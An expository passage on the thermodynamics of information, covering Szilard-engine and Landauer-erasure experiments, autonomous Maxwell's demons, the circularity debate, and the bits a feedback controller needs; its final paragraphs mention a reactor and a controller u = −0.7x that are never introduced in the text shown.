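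*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) describes an electronic version of Szilard's engine that came closer to the limit. It had two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin and one extra electron that could be on either. A detector found the electron, and a quick change in voltage trapped it there. The team then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, while heat from the metal helped the electron hop between the islands again. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine delivered an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. In cycles without errors in measurement or response, the average was about 0.9 kT ln 2. Without any measurement, the same procedure would have consumed about 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle.

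In results first published in 2012, Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing a memory. Their memory was a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre across, which a laser could hold in either of two neighbouring positions. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the positions, moved the water so that it pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. The bead ended on the left wherever it had started. Faster erasure releases more heat because of friction. The curve they fitted to their measurements gives about 1.5 kT for a push of 10 seconds and 0.9 kT for one of 40 seconds. When they estimated the limit for very slow pushes from the data, they got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.69 kT.

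These averages include only the attempts in which the bead ended up on the left. In the slowest series about a fifth of the attempts failed, and the average over all attempts was only 0.26 kT. This doesn't break the law, because the lower limit for an erasure that works 80 per cent of the time is 0.19 kT. Single attempts sometimes gave off less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, which the principle allows because it applies to averages.

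The review *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) reports that *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* also measured a similar procedure that erased nothing, and that the comparison showed the heat came from the erasure rather than from handling the bead.

### Demons that are part of the machine

In an 1870 letter, Maxwell wrote that only the "intelligent action of a mere guiding agent" could defeat the usual behaviour of heat (quoted in Kutvonen, Koski and Ala-Nissila, 2015, *Thermodynamics and efficiency of an autonomous on-chip Maxwell's demon*). In the experiments above, a computer or a research team played the agent, but more recent models work without an agent.

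*Work and information processing in a solvable model of Maxwell's demon* (Mandal and Jarzynski, 2012) describes a device in which heat randomly moves a pointer among three positions, A, B and C. A tape of bits passes by at a constant speed. The pointer can move freely between A and B and between B and C, but it can go from C to A only by flipping the adjacent bit from 0 to 1, and from A to C only by flipping it from 1 to 0. If every bit arrives as 0, the pointer may go round and back while it is next to a bit, but it can't make a net backward turn, and every 1 on the outgoing tape records one full forward turn. If each turn lifts a weight, the device converts heat into work.

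Suppose that one lift takes an energy of kT and that each bit stays long enough to reach equilibrium with the pointer. About 27 per cent of the bits then leave as 1, so the device does 0.27 kT of work per bit. The tape began blank, with zero entropy, and now has an entropy of 0.58 nats per bit. Clearing it would take at least 0.58 kT of work per bit, so a blank tape is a kind of fuel. If the weight is heavy enough, the device runs in reverse, and the falling weight clears a random tape. Mandal and Jarzynski observe that one can regard the pointer as an active demon that writes on a passive tape, or regard the tape's tendency to become disordered as what drives the pointer; the equations are the same in both cases.

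Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, treat any two connected systems in this way, provided that they influence each other's random jumps but never jump at the same moment. If X gains information about Y at a steady rate of J nats per second, the entropy of X's surroundings must rise by at least kJ per second, and the entropy of Y's surroundings can fall by at most kJ per second. When it falls, someone who monitors only Y sees an apparent violation of the second law. Adding the two bounds cancels the information terms and gives the ordinary second law for the combined system, so information enters the calculation only when X and Y are treated separately.

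Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues (2015), in *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator*, built a system and its demon on one chip. The system includes a small metal island that electrons pass through one at a time, and the demon is a second island beside it. When an electron enters the first island, another leaves the second, and the positive charge this creates holds the first electron back. When that electron escapes, an electron returns to the second island and repels the next arrival. The electrons therefore climb an energy barrier both entering and leaving the first island, and they take the energy from the heat of the metal around them.

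With a current of about four million electrons a second, the system cooled at about 6 attowatts (6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts) while the demon heated up at about 19. A voltage source supplied the difference. When the team locked the demon's charge in place, one side of the system could still cool, but the system as a whole warmed up. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one measured the heat the demon itself gave off. From that heat, the team used a model to calculate that the demon acquired about 25 million nats of information per second, so the experiment is direct evidence about heat but only indirect evidence about information.

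### Does the explanation assume the second law?

Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, argue that appeals to information fail to explain why demons are impossible. They pose a dilemma, which Norton restated in 2005. If the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to both, and the argument against the demon assumes its conclusion. If they don't, a defender of the law needs a new physical principle with independent support. Landauer's principle can't be that principle if its proof relies on the second law, as the proof with the two-state memory did.

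In *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Bub (2002) replies that Earman and Norton are mistaken, and that acquiring information need not produce entropy but destroying it must. Another common reply is that Szilard's engine would break the second law if erasure produced no entropy. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the law can be broken. Bennett accepted in 2003 that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defended it as a good way to explain why a demon fails.

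The charge of circularity seems right. Sagawa and Ueda's memory starts in thermal equilibrium with its bath, and Mandal and Jarzynski choose the rates of their pointer's jumps to suit a device in contact with a bath. Both models are ordinary thermal systems by construction, so they can't give an independent reason to believe the second law. But an engineer can use them to calculate things that the law alone doesn't give, such as how much work a demon with a 10 per cent error rate can extract.

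A demon can also fail for reasons that don't involve information. Marian Smoluchowski argued in 1912 that a trapdoor light enough for a single molecule to open would itself shake with heat and let molecules through in both directions. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton makes a related objection to Bennett's claim that measurement need not create entropy. An almost perfectly reversible process has almost nothing to drive it forward, so at the scale of molecules it wanders back and forth and doesn't reliably finish. To make the finished state 19 times as likely as the starting one, the process must create entropy of k ln 19, or about 2.9k. That is over four times Landauer's k ln 2, and the requirement would apply to measuring as much as to erasing.

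The bead experiment doesn't settle this. The heat approached Landauer's limit, but that figure covers only the bead and the water. The laser and the motor that moved the water drove each step to completion, and nobody counted the entropy they produced.

### How many bits does a controller need?

Control theory has its own limits on information, which apply even when energy is no concern. In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that a controller with feedback can reduce a plant's entropy by at most the maximum reduction possible without feedback plus the mutual information between the plant's state and the controller's action.

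Suppose a dial is equally likely to be at 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its position has an entropy of 2 bits. A controller can turn the dial by any number of steps, but if it does so without information about the position, all four positions remain equally likely. If a sensor reports whether the dial is at 2 or above, the controller can turn it back two steps whenever it is, which leaves only 0 and 1. The controller has then used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. The first part of the limit matters for plants that settle without being measured. In the bead experiment, the moving water removed a bit of uncertainty although nobody looked at the bead, and the entropy left as heat.

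The data-rate theorem, which several groups of control theorists proved around the same time, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise a plant that drifts away from its target. For example, in the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), the gap x from the target doubles at every step without control. Suppose the controller knows only that the gap lies somewhere in a range 16 degrees wide. One bit can indicate which half of the range contains the gap, narrowing the range to 8 degrees, but the doubling widens it to 16 again by the next step. The input u shifts the range but can't narrow it. One bit per step is therefore only enough to keep the uncertainty from growing, and even that fails if there are small unpredictable disturbances. With two bits per step, the range shrinks from 16 to 8 to 4 degrees at successive steps. A controller needs more than one bit per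 step to stabilise this plant, however it uses them.

In general, stabilizing a linear plant takes more than the sum of log₂ |λ| bits per step, where the λ are the factors by which its growing parts multiply at each step. The reactor's gap grows by a factor of 1.2 each minute, so the controller needs more than log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits a minute. One bit can halve the range, so one bit every three minutes is enough, because the range grows by a factor of 1.2³ = 1.73 between messages. Over four minutes the range grows by a factor of 1.2⁴ = 2.07, which is more than one bit can offset.

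The controller u = −0.7x uses far more than this, because it reads the exact gap. For a quantity with variance S and a bell-shaped measurement error with variance N, Sagawa and Ueda give the mutual information as ½ ln (1 + S/N), which grows without limit as the error shrinks to zero. By their bound on measurement and erasure, an exact reading would take unlimited energy, but a nearly exact one takes very little. Making the error ten times smaller adds about 2.3 nats, which corresponds to about 10⁻²⁰ joules at room temperature. A microprocessor running on a thousandth of a watt uses that much in about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. The reactor's engineer can safely ignore this energy, but for a device that moves single electrons, it is comparable to everything the device can gain.
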